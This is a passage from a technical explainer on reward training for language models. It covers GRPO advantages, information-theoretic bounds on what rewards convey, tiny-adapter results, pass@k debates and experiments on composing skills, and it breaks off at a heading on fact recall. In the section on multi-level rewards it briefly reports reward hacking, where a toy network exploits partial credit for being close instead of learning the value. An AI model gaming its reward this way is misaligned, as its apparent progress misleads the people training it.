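If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage would be 0/0. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the advantage is 0 instead. The group then contributes no gradient from reward, even if some answers were nearly right. The same is true when all eight answers are correct. PPO still makes a wrong answer slightly less likely if its value function predicted a reward of 0.1, but this effect disappears once the prediction falls to zero.

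Many developers therefore train only on questions that the starting model gets right some of the time, for example 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Developers also disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong, and some variants leave this step out. But a hard question that the model gets right only once in eight attempts may be the most useful one to train on.

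Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for giving rare successes more weight. If p is the probability of a correct answer, training on a right-or-wrong reward maximises p, whereas pretraining maximises ln p. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a question the model gets right once in a hundred tries has a hundred times as much weight as it would if training maximised p. Their method computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and then dividing by that mean instead of the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +3 and each wrong one gets −1.

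One test used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. An image classifier guessed the category and got a reward of 1 if it was right. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with 1,024 guesses per picture. Training on the correct labels worked well, and the new method closely matched it with 1,024 guesses. So a reward of 1 or 0 could replace the labels when rare successes were given enough weight, but this took many guesses per picture. Someone who picks among 1,000 categories at random 1,024 times has about a 64 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once. Random guesses are much less likely to produce an unfamiliar surname or date.

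### Comparison with dopamine learning

| | Dopamine, on the TD account | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Future reward from the present state | Reward still to come at each token | Average reward for this prompt |
| Does it learn from later predictions? | Yes | Usually, in part | No |
| What changes | Connections in the striatum and other regions that dopamine reaches | Usually all weights of the policy and the value function | Usually all weights of the policy |
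| Knowledge beforehand | Often little about the task | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Pretraining and fine-tuning |

The subtraction is the closest part of the analogy. GRPO's reward minus the group's mean is a reward prediction error, like the bracketed term in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. When all eight answers are right, the model learns nothing from them, like the rat in the blocking experiment. But the rat keeps its expectation from one day to the next, whereas GRPO calculates a new one from each group and then discards it.

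GRPO waits for the final score and gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so its error is not a temporal-difference (TD) error. If a model makes a mistake in its working, corrects it and still reaches 77, the mistake gets the same +1.73 as the rest of the answer. Steps that are more common in right answers than in wrong ones are favoured overall only after many groups. GRPO has no equivalent of the gradual backward shift of dopamine activity in mice. PPO is much closer to the brain account because it is an actor-critic method whose critic produces TD errors before the final reward arrives.

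*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for temporal-difference (TD) errors inside the language model itself. It estimates the value at the end of each paragraph of an answer by letting the model finish the answer several times from that point, and treats the change in value between paragraphs as the TD error. It reports that a small set of units encodes these errors, and calls them "dopamine neurons". The name is too strong if these units only register that an answer has become better or worse, because dopamine can also cause learning. Artificial bursts of dopamine made rats learn about a blocked cue, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it writes.

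A policy gradient usually adjusts all of a language model's weights, including the ones it uses to recall facts. So the brain's partly separate systems for habits and facts are no reason to expect reward training to change a model's skills without affecting its factual knowledge.

Prior knowledge makes an even bigger difference. A rat new to a lever has to find the right action by accident, while a pretrained model may solve a problem on its second try. The model is more like the child who was already considering "Paris" when the teacher nodded.

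A language model's action is a piece of text, which can state a fact, whereas an animal's stronger tendency to press a lever doesn't record what the lever brings. If reward makes the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" more probable, it has changed the model's output about France, even though the reward was only a number.

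## How much a reward can tell the learner

A teacher can show a pupil the right answer or only say whether the pupil's own answer is right. Both help, but they give the pupil different amounts of information, which information theory measures in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The case against learning facts from reward has three premises. First, when a language model trains on the outcomes of its own answers, only the reward gives it new information about the right answer, because the model wrote everything else itself. Second, a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and far less if the model nearly always fails. Third, an arbitrary fact takes many bits to specify. If all three are true, a model needs a great many attempts to learn from reward a fact that a single sentence could state.

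### The cost of guessing

If a model answers correctly with probability p, the reward for one answer carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model is right half the time, 0.47 when it is right one time in ten, and 0.011 when it is right one time in a thousand. It is also 0.011 when the model is wrong one time in a thousand, since a reward that the learner can predict is hardly news. At the success rates of 20 to 80 per cent that many developers aim for, the limit never falls below 0.72 bits.

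Suppose a model has to learn the birth date of an invented person, which could be any of 1,024 days. Specifying one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, in this case 10. A sentence that gives the date supplies all 10. If the model guesses at random, a wrong guess rules out one day and gives about 0.0014 bits. A right guess gives all 10, but the model needs 1,024 guesses on average to get one. In GRPO, a group of 16 guesses contains a right one about 1.6 per cent of the time, and the other groups contribute no gradient from reward.

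| Equally likely answers | Bits in a shown answer | Bits in the verdict on one guess | Chance of a right answer in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 99% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.011 | 1.6% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.00002 | 0.0015% |

A learner that remembered its failures would do better, because it would never guess the same day twice. It would need about 512 guesses on average and would be certain of the date after 1,023. Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that no method can improve on this if the learner can only submit complete answers to a checker. After n checks, its chance of success is at most the combined probability of the n + 1 most likely answers, where the extra one is an unchecked final guess. Sixteen checks on the birth date therefore give at most a 17 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Ten yes-or-no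 questions would be enough if the learner could ask each time whether the date falls in the earlier half of the remaining days, but a checker that only judges complete dates doesn't allow such questions.

A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, describes a toy test of this. A small network had to memorise one random value. When it was shown the value, it needed two attempts, however many possible values there were. When it received only a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 attempts for 10 possible values, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. If each reward carried a full bit, as the post assumes, the gap for 100 values would be only about sevenfold. The measured gap was about 65-fold, which makes more sense given that a right-or-wrong reward for a one-in-a-hundred guess carries 0.08 bits. This is weak evidence, since one blogger ran one task on a very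 simple network, and a version with a language model reached the target in only 3 of 120 runs.

### Counting the bits in a training run

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at that AI company published in 2025, gives a more formal version of the premise that only the reward is informative. A policy-gradient step multiplies two things: the direction S that makes the sampled answer more probable, and the advantage A. The direction depends on the model and on the text it wrote. Given the training so far, it carries no information about R, the unknown rule by which the checker gives rewards. If G is the resulting step, then

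I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R) = I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A),

where I(X; R) is the information that X carries about R, and every term takes the history of training as given. The first inequality holds because multiplying S by A can't create information. The equality holds because S alone carries none about R. The last inequality holds because nothing can carry more information than its own entropy, H. If the advantage can take B different values, the limit is log₂ B bits per answer, however large the model is and however long the answer.

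In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems from the MATH collection, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million answers, using automatic checks and without giving it supervised examples first. The same limit of one bit per answer gives about two thirds of a megabyte.

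To memorise its training text exactly, a model would need to store around one bit per token. Thinking Machines therefore estimates that, for answers thousands of tokens long, a model absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token from reward training than from supervised training. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the reduction per hour of training at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times.

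These totals are upper limits, and for arbitrary facts they are much too high. Ten thousand invented birth dates at 10 bits each come to 100,000 bits, well under the limit for a run with 320,000 rewards. But a model that made 32 random guesses at each date would be right at least once for only about 308 of the 10,000 people, and would earn no reward for the rest. Its low success rate limits it much more than the size of each reward does.

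### How small the change can be

If rewards carry little information, a reward-trained model should be able to store what it learned in a small change to its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a way to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W of the model and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant and training changes only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 correction to it has 8,192 trainable numbers.

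Thinking Machines compared LoRA, which trains low-rank adapters, with training all the weights. In supervised training, LoRA did worse than full training once the data exceeded what the adapters could hold. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. Most of these reinforcement learning runs used Llama 3.1 8B because Qwen models had been pretrained on mathematics, which would have made it harder to see what the rewards added.

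The result fits the information argument but is only a weak test of it. A rank-1 adapter for this model still has 3 million trainable parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter may have had room for about 6 million bits, while the rewards could supply only 320,000.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, corrects each matrix by

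W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix and pick out its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, each of which controls a random mix of those directions. Many layers can share the same numbers.

Reward training that adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, reward training reached 95 per cent and supervised training 84.

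Those 26 bytes are 208 bits. The training run used 7,500 problems, four answers to each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The adapter could store at most a few hundred of them, yet the model improved. Since 208 bits can hold only 20 of the invented birth dates, the improvement can't have come from storing many new facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have contained the knowledge it needed, and that training may have changed only its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

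The size of the improvement is less certain. A table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, not 76, and a version with 13 trained numbers at 91.8, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The versions in the table were trained on harder problems, and the baseline comes from another research group, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The two baseline scores could differ because of how the testers prompted the model or read its answers. If so, part of the 15-point gain might reflect learning to present answers in the expected form. Across the six tests in the table, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 when all the weights were trainable, so training only 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the average gain from full training.

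The model family also mattered. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues say Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, training the 13 numbers may mostly have made an existing skill easier to use.

Parameter counts are also a crude measure of information. A 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits, but its last few digits may make no difference to the model's answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) instead measured description length, the number of bits needed to write the update in compressed form. They rounded each trained number to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits per number.

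Their purpose was to guarantee how well a trained model would do on new questions. With 95 per cent confidence, its true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m],

where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training questions and n is the number of answers sampled for each. Suppose an update takes 5,000 bits, and the model tries 456,285 mathematics problems 64 times each. The subtraction is then about 7 percentage points. The guarantee is possible because 5,000 bits can't hold the answers to 456,285 problems, so a model that does well on them must have learned something more general. With an update 10,000 times larger, the subtraction would exceed 100 points and the guarantee would be worthless.

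Zhu and colleagues obtained guarantees of accuracy above that of the untrained model in mathematics, programming, database queries and general knowledge. Their compressed models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of the ordinary LoRA models they came from, and were on average 14,796 times smaller. For general knowledge, this is good evidence that small updates can raise scores without the model memorising the training answers. Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format, though, because an answer to those questions counted as correct only if the model put it in a box.

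A small update does not prove that the training signal was sparse. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter on rewards and then distilled it into the small one, token by token. Training scores were about 10 per cent higher than when the small adapter was trained directly on rewards. Token-by-token correction of a model's own text worked well at a similar scale, so the 13-number supervised models seem to have done worse because they had to imitate someone else's solutions.

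### Information from outside the reward

The assumption that only the reward is informative fits a model that answers a question from its own knowledge and receives a score, but it fits many other kinds of reinforcement learning poorly. For example, a learner driver who fails her test can learn from having seen which kerb she hit, as well as from the one-word verdict.

In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), Lu, Van Roy and colleagues describe an agent that acts and then receives an observation. The reward is a number calculated from the history, the action and the observation, so it can't contain any information that those three lack, and they usually contain more. In one of their examples, an agent helping someone replace a light bulb asks for the wattage. The reply is useful to the agent whether or not the conversation ends well. In their view, an agent should gather a bit of information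 only if it is worth the reward given up to get it.

Language models that use tools receive such observations too. In the database task that Zhu and colleagues used, the model could query the database for up to five turns before giving its final answer. The reward had three levels, so it carried at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while a single database reply could list every column in a table. An error message from a program or a written comment from a teacher could also contain the correct answer. The formal argument can then no longer treat S as uninformative, because the text of the episode includes material that the model didn't write. But the model doesn't automatically remember what it observes. If training adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own words, the contents of a database reply affect the weights only through what the model writes next.

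The same distinction applies to animals. The rats that explored Tolman and Honzik's maze without food could see where each turn led, and a learner that predicts its next observation can learn from every step. Thinking Machines similarly concedes that model-based methods might learn much more from each episode, and that the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients.

Value estimates are a less clear exception. A temporal-difference learner gets an error at every step, and in a maze these errors carry far more than one reward's worth of information because each depends partly on which place the rat has just reached. When a language model works through a problem alone, its next state adds only the token it has just produced, so the steps bring in no new information from outside. PPO's critic can still show that an answer went wrong halfway through, which the final score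 doesn't. But the critic learned to do this from earlier rewards and from pretraining, so it can pass information from one answer to another without adding to the total.

A reward can also have more than two levels. If the score for a birth date were the number of days by which the guess was wrong, one guess would leave at most two candidates. A policy gradient may not be able to use that information, because the training step doesn't calculate the candidates from the score. It only makes better-scoring guesses more common. In the toy experiment, a reward based on distance did much worse than right-or-wrong feedback. The network needed 7,004 attempts when there were 10 possible values, and with 100 values it still hadn't succeeded after 10,000 attempts. The blogger blames reward hacking, since the network could collect partial credit for being close.

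Information theory also doesn't measure the effort of working something out. The sum of the primes below 20 follows from arithmetic that a language model has already learned, so in principle learning that it is 77 requires no new information about the world. Finding the answer and making it easy to produce may still improve the model a great deal. A person's birth date, however, can't be worked out by reasoning.

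### What the learner already knows

The premise about arbitrary facts assumes that all the answers are equally likely, but a pretrained model rarely gives them equal probabilities. The child who has heard of Paris, Lyon and Marseille might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the capital of France. Seeing the answer would then give her 1.49 bits on average. If she guesses each city with those same probabilities, the teacher's right-or-wrong verdict gives her 0.91 bits on average, more than half as much.

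When there are only two candidates, a verdict carries as much information as the answer. If the choices are "Lyon" and "Paris", a shake of the head at "Lyon" means "Paris". The Ghent students could likewise work out the correct word from a buzz, because they were choosing between two framed words. With four framed words, a buzz would have left three possibilities.

On average, the verdict never supplies more information than the correct answer, because anyone who sees the answer can work out the verdict. Reward can seem more informative for a model that is usually right if an average is compared with a single case. When a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, seeing that answer supplies only 0.15 bits, while H(0.9) is 0.47. But 0.15 is the information in one particular answer, while 0.47 is an average over right and wrong outcomes.

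Knowledge from other sources can greatly reduce the number of checks a learner needs. Yueksel shows that when all answers are equally likely, each well-chosen bit of outside information halves that number. If the model read that the invented person was born in a particular stretch of 16 days, it has 6 of the 10 bits, and 15 checks are enough to be certain of the date. Pretraining supplies this kind of information about a huge number of real facts, so a reward that comes after it may only need to supply the last bit or two.

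The mathematical limit applies to the best possible learner, however, and real learners can fall far short of it because they don't always use the information they receive. Yueksel also gave a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, clues about a string of hidden bits. Within a fixed amount of training, it used all the information in the clues when there were 5 hidden bits and none of it when there were 11.

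The premise also treats each fact separately. If a learner has to choose between two rules, each of which determines the answers to a thousand questions, one bit can determine all thousand answers. For instance, a model might sometimes answer immediately and sometimes check its working first. A few rewards could make it check more often and improve its answers to questions it has never seen.

### Why a few bits can be enough

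Skeptics of reward training often extend the argument from information per answer to information per unit of computation, which is the number of answers a model can produce with that computation multiplied by the bits it learns from each. Both numbers are low in reward training. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets one score, and that score carries almost no information if the model nearly always fails. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 100,000 guesses on average to complete "The sky is" with "blue", whereas next-token prediction supplies the word. On this view, pretraining has to make success reasonably common before rewards can teach the model much.

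This explains why developers don't teach a language model English by reward, but not why reward training improves pretrained models so quickly, sometimes within a few dozen steps. The usual explanation is that reward provides few bits but all of them concern the task, while most of the information in ordinary text is about something else. When a model learns to reproduce a worked solution to a problem about buying apples, it has to predict the buyer's name, the choice between "so" and "therefore", and the layout of the sums, none of which affects whether the answer is right.

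Morris and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain their results with 13 numbers. Supervised training has no reward to mark which features of a solution matter, so the learner has to use some of its small capacity on irrelevant ones. A reward-trained learner generates many solutions to the same problem. Features that help tend to appear in the solutions that earn a reward, so their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

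The reply is persuasive for mathematics, where a model may need only a small change in how it uses what it knows. Their experiments covered only mathematics, and they say the results may not carry over to subjects such as science or creative writing. The reply is much weaker for arbitrary facts. When the task is to give someone's birth date, all 10 bits of the date are relevant, so there is no irrelevant information for reward to leave out. Learning one person's date also doesn't help with anyone else's.

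## Skills that reward training adds or brings out

If training 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics, reward may only be bringing out a skill the model already had. Reward might also help a learner combine existing skills into a new one. Suppose a pupil can add and multiply single digits, but often slips. Marking her answers right or wrong might make her slip less often. It might also lead her to combine the two operations into long multiplication, which she couldn't do before. A much bolder claim is that marks alone could teach multiplication to a pupil who had no idea what it was.

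Almost everyone agrees that reward training makes language models more reliable at what they can already do. The main dispute is whether it also combines old skills into new ones. There is little evidence that it creates skills with no precursor.

### Many tries at the same problem

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers compare the model before reward training (the base model) with the trained one, and give both many tries at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success is

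1 − (1 − p)^k.

If k is large enough, pass@k should distinguish a skill that a model uses unreliably from one it lacks. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Training has then raised pass@1 from 5 to 45 per cent but lowered pass@128 from 99.9 to 50 per cent.

Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

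pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With eight answers, two of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

The main weakness of this measure is that lucky guesses count as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so about a thousand random guesses would probably include the right one. Even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so the claim that "the base model could already do it" is meaningful only for a stated number of tries.

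### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems with pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

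They also followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training (all scores are percentages):

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, unseen problems | pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Over the last 300 steps, the model's score with one try per problem rose 16 points on the problems it was practising, but only 3 on unseen ones. With 256 tries per problem, its score on unseen problems fell by more than 4 points. Most of that later training seems to have been rehearsal of particular problems.

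On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the base version of a similar model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base version solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, only one of which the base version had not solved.

Guessing doesn't explain much of this. A program has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues checked the base model's working by hand on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound working. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

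Some kinds of training can raise a model above its base model's curve. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed above its base model at every k, as one would expect if worked solutions can supply methods that a score can't.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes the same pattern in their own training. With 64 tries per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten the base model had failed. The team therefore cancelled a longer run. It had not tested ProRL, a 2025 recipe that trains for many more steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model used for the drift penalty. ProRL's developers reported that their trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Their gains were large on some difficult tasks and levelled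 off on others.

### Do the averages hide new skills?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates the ability of base models because it counts right answers with faulty working. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an answer only if the working (the "chain of thought") is also correct and complete. Another language model judged the working for each answer several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even with 1,024 tries per problem.

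They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the working. Suppose a fifth of the model's attempts use sound working, which leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use faulty working, which does so 30 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Sound attempts average 0.48 above this and faulty ones 0.12 below, so training makes sound working more common.

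This is good evidence that reward training makes reasoning more reliable, but weaker evidence that it adds new reasoning. The judge could reject a base model's working for skipping steps, even if the method was right. The gap was also less apparent on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on a third test that included many physics problems.

A falling average could also hide some gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only the problems that the base model had failed to solve, and found that some became solvable during training. Part of this could be chance, because a problem that the base model solves once in 500 tries has a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 tries and a 40 per cent chance of being solved in the next 256. But the paper also reports that training only on the hardest questions, which had gone unsolved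 in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, and chance in picking the problems can't explain that. The paper attributes the overall decline to overtraining, which narrows the range of a model's answers whether or not it has learned anything new.

Studies of models' internal activity haven't settled whether training adds skills or brings out existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, whose link with reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. It interprets them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch, though the model could already have had the features and used them for something else. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model produced but not how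 it represented arithmetic errors internally.

### Combining two known functions

Nobody can be sure what an ordinary model has already learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided much of this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes vowels, and another removes repeated neighbouring letters. Applying them to "banana" gives "bn" in that order and "bnn" in the opposite order, so a model has to track the order as well as remember what each function does.

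The researchers first gave Llama 3.1 8B the function definitions and had it solve examples. They kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting prompts and answers, so that it learned to apply each function from its name alone. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second stage, they trained copies of the model on either single functions or pairs, without the definitions. The test used functions that the model had not combined in that stage.

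| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, single functions only | Below 25% | Near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reward, pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reward training on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of four from about 1 to 15 per cent, although the model had never practised combining more than two. Practising single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90 per cent but barely improved accuracy on longer chains. So the gain required both reward training and tasks that combined functions.

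With five functions, the reward-trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one try to about 25 at 1,024, the opposite of the pass@k trend that Yue and colleagues found. With one or two functions, where the base model already did well given enough tries, the lead shrank. Yuan and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier studies found no new skills because they trained and tested on problems that base models could mostly solve already.

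The model's mistakes changed too. On three-function problems, the other versions ignored the combination in more than half of their answers. The version rewarded on pairs never did, and most of its errors came from misapplying a single function.

The skill also carried over in part to Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). After reward training on string functions alone, a model that had separately learned the basics of Countdown improved its accuracy with three numbers from about 17 to 35 per cent. With four numbers, its accuracy was only about 6 per cent. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

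Llama did not learn to combine functions from scratch. The computer code it was pretrained on surely included nested functions, and it solved about 5 per cent of the three-function problems before the second stage. But it became able to combine functions identified only by name, to depths it had never practised, which is more than an improvement in reliability.

### Combining stored facts with given ones

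Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (earlier titled *From Atomic to Composite*), found a similar condition using facts instead of functions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on invented biographies, teaching it to recall some facts from its weights and to read others from the prompt. The combined task required both. For example, the model might be asked for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. It might read in the prompt who the editor is and then have to recall who her partner is.

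Supervised training on the combined task gave 90 per cent accuracy on familiar types of question, but only 18 per cent when a question involved a relation, such as "adviser", that was absent from the training questions. (Another table gives 8 per cent for what seems to be the same test.) Supervised training on recalling and reading separately gave 35 and 24 per cent. Reward training on the combined task then nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the two skills separately, but hardly helped models that had started on the combined task. Models that had learned only one skill didn't generalise well either.

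The reward-trained model kept its lead even at 512 tries when it had separate skills to build on, but lost it by 32 tries when it did not. Before reward training, 86 per cent of the errors in the questions it kept getting wrong came from reading the prompt. Reward training taught the model to connect the prompt with stored facts. Afterwards, 70 per cent of the errors came from recalling those facts, usually near the end of the chain.

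### Building shortcuts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a model from scratch on a puzzle with known rules for replacing strings of letters, so they could check every step it wrote. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". A model that goes straight from "bae" to "a" has merged two steps into a valid shortcut. Pretraining included only single steps.

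The researchers then gave the model problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed, and rewarded only a correct final symbol in the required format. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems, with 1,024 tries at each. After reward training, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

It first became better at single steps. Shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

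Rejection fine-tuning produced plenty of shortcuts too, but many were invalid. It copies every step of a correct answer, including any bad step that did no harm. GRPO also learns from wrong answers. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and five wrong ones. The advantages of those six answers add up to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, so training tends to make the shortcut rarer.

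This is the best evidence here that reward can combine steps a model already knows into a procedure it had almost never used. The result also partly held in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, which learned shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits and applied them to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

### Generalising and forgetting

A new skill is worth less if it works only on the training task or displaces older skills. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested whether skills carry over to changed tasks in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one task, a text-only version of a navigation test called V-IRL, a model had to find its way through city streets from written instructions and descriptions of the views. It learned to give directions by compass point, then had to give them in another form, such as left and right. Reward training raised the share of correct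 steps under the changed directions from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3 per cent. A score that low suggests that the supervised model kept giving directions in the old form, so the drop may reflect a rigid output habit more than a lost ability to navigate.

Reward training doesn't always generalise. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used artificial tasks that reveal which strategy a model follows. Some models learned the intended strategy and used it on the training task, but used a brittle alternative in other domains. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which reward training on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised training did. It also cites work in which models improved by learning superficial rules of thumb.

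Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that reward training causes less forgetting because it changes the model less in teaching it a new task. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in its usual style 30 per cent of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 1 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Ideal reward training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two kinds of right answer, so the usual style rises to 97 per cent and the unfamiliar one to 3. Supervised training on examples in the unfamiliar style pushes that style towards 100 per cent. Both models end up always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the model has moved, is ln(1/0.31), or 1.2, after reward training and ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, after supervised training.

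In their experiments, this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot of its older tasks. Learning from its own answers (on-policy training) tends to keep a model close to its starting point, but a model can also stay close without reward. In a small test case, the researchers calculated which correct answers would move the model least, and supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reward training.

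### Is this procedural learning?

Yuan and colleagues compare their results to a 1982 theory by the psychologist John Anderson, in which people acquire cognitive skills by combining existing ones and then making the combination automatic. The shortcuts in the letter puzzle fit this theory well. They emerged slowly through practice, and each replaced a series of steps that the model already performed with a single step. The model also needed to learn the parts separately, much as the amnesic patients improved with unfamiliar tools only if someone explained the tools again each day. In both cases, practice improved the use of knowledge that had to come from elsewhere.

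The likeness is much weaker in how the skill is stored and used. Amnesic patients' performance on a task they had learned by trial and error collapsed when its format changed, whereas practice with string functions helped a model play Countdown. Part of the models' skill is writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which is closer to following a recipe than to mirror drawing. The models also lack the brain's partial separation between systems for habits and for facts.

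These results also do not show that the models have formed habits in the psychologist's sense. A model whose weights no longer change will keep producing the answers that training rewarded, but a goal-directed rat would also keep pressing the lever if it had not learned that the food had gone bad. None of these experiments tried a fairer equivalent of devaluation, which would be to tell the model in the prompt that a once-rewarded kind of answer is now unwanted and see whether it stops.

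## Recall of facts a model already holds

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Google's Gemma 2 9B answers "BMW" about three times in four. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Yet signals inside the model rank "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all its wrong answers. The right answer seems to be in the weights in some form, but the model rarely gives it.

If this is common, reward could improve a model's factual answers just by making stored facts easier to recall.

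### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

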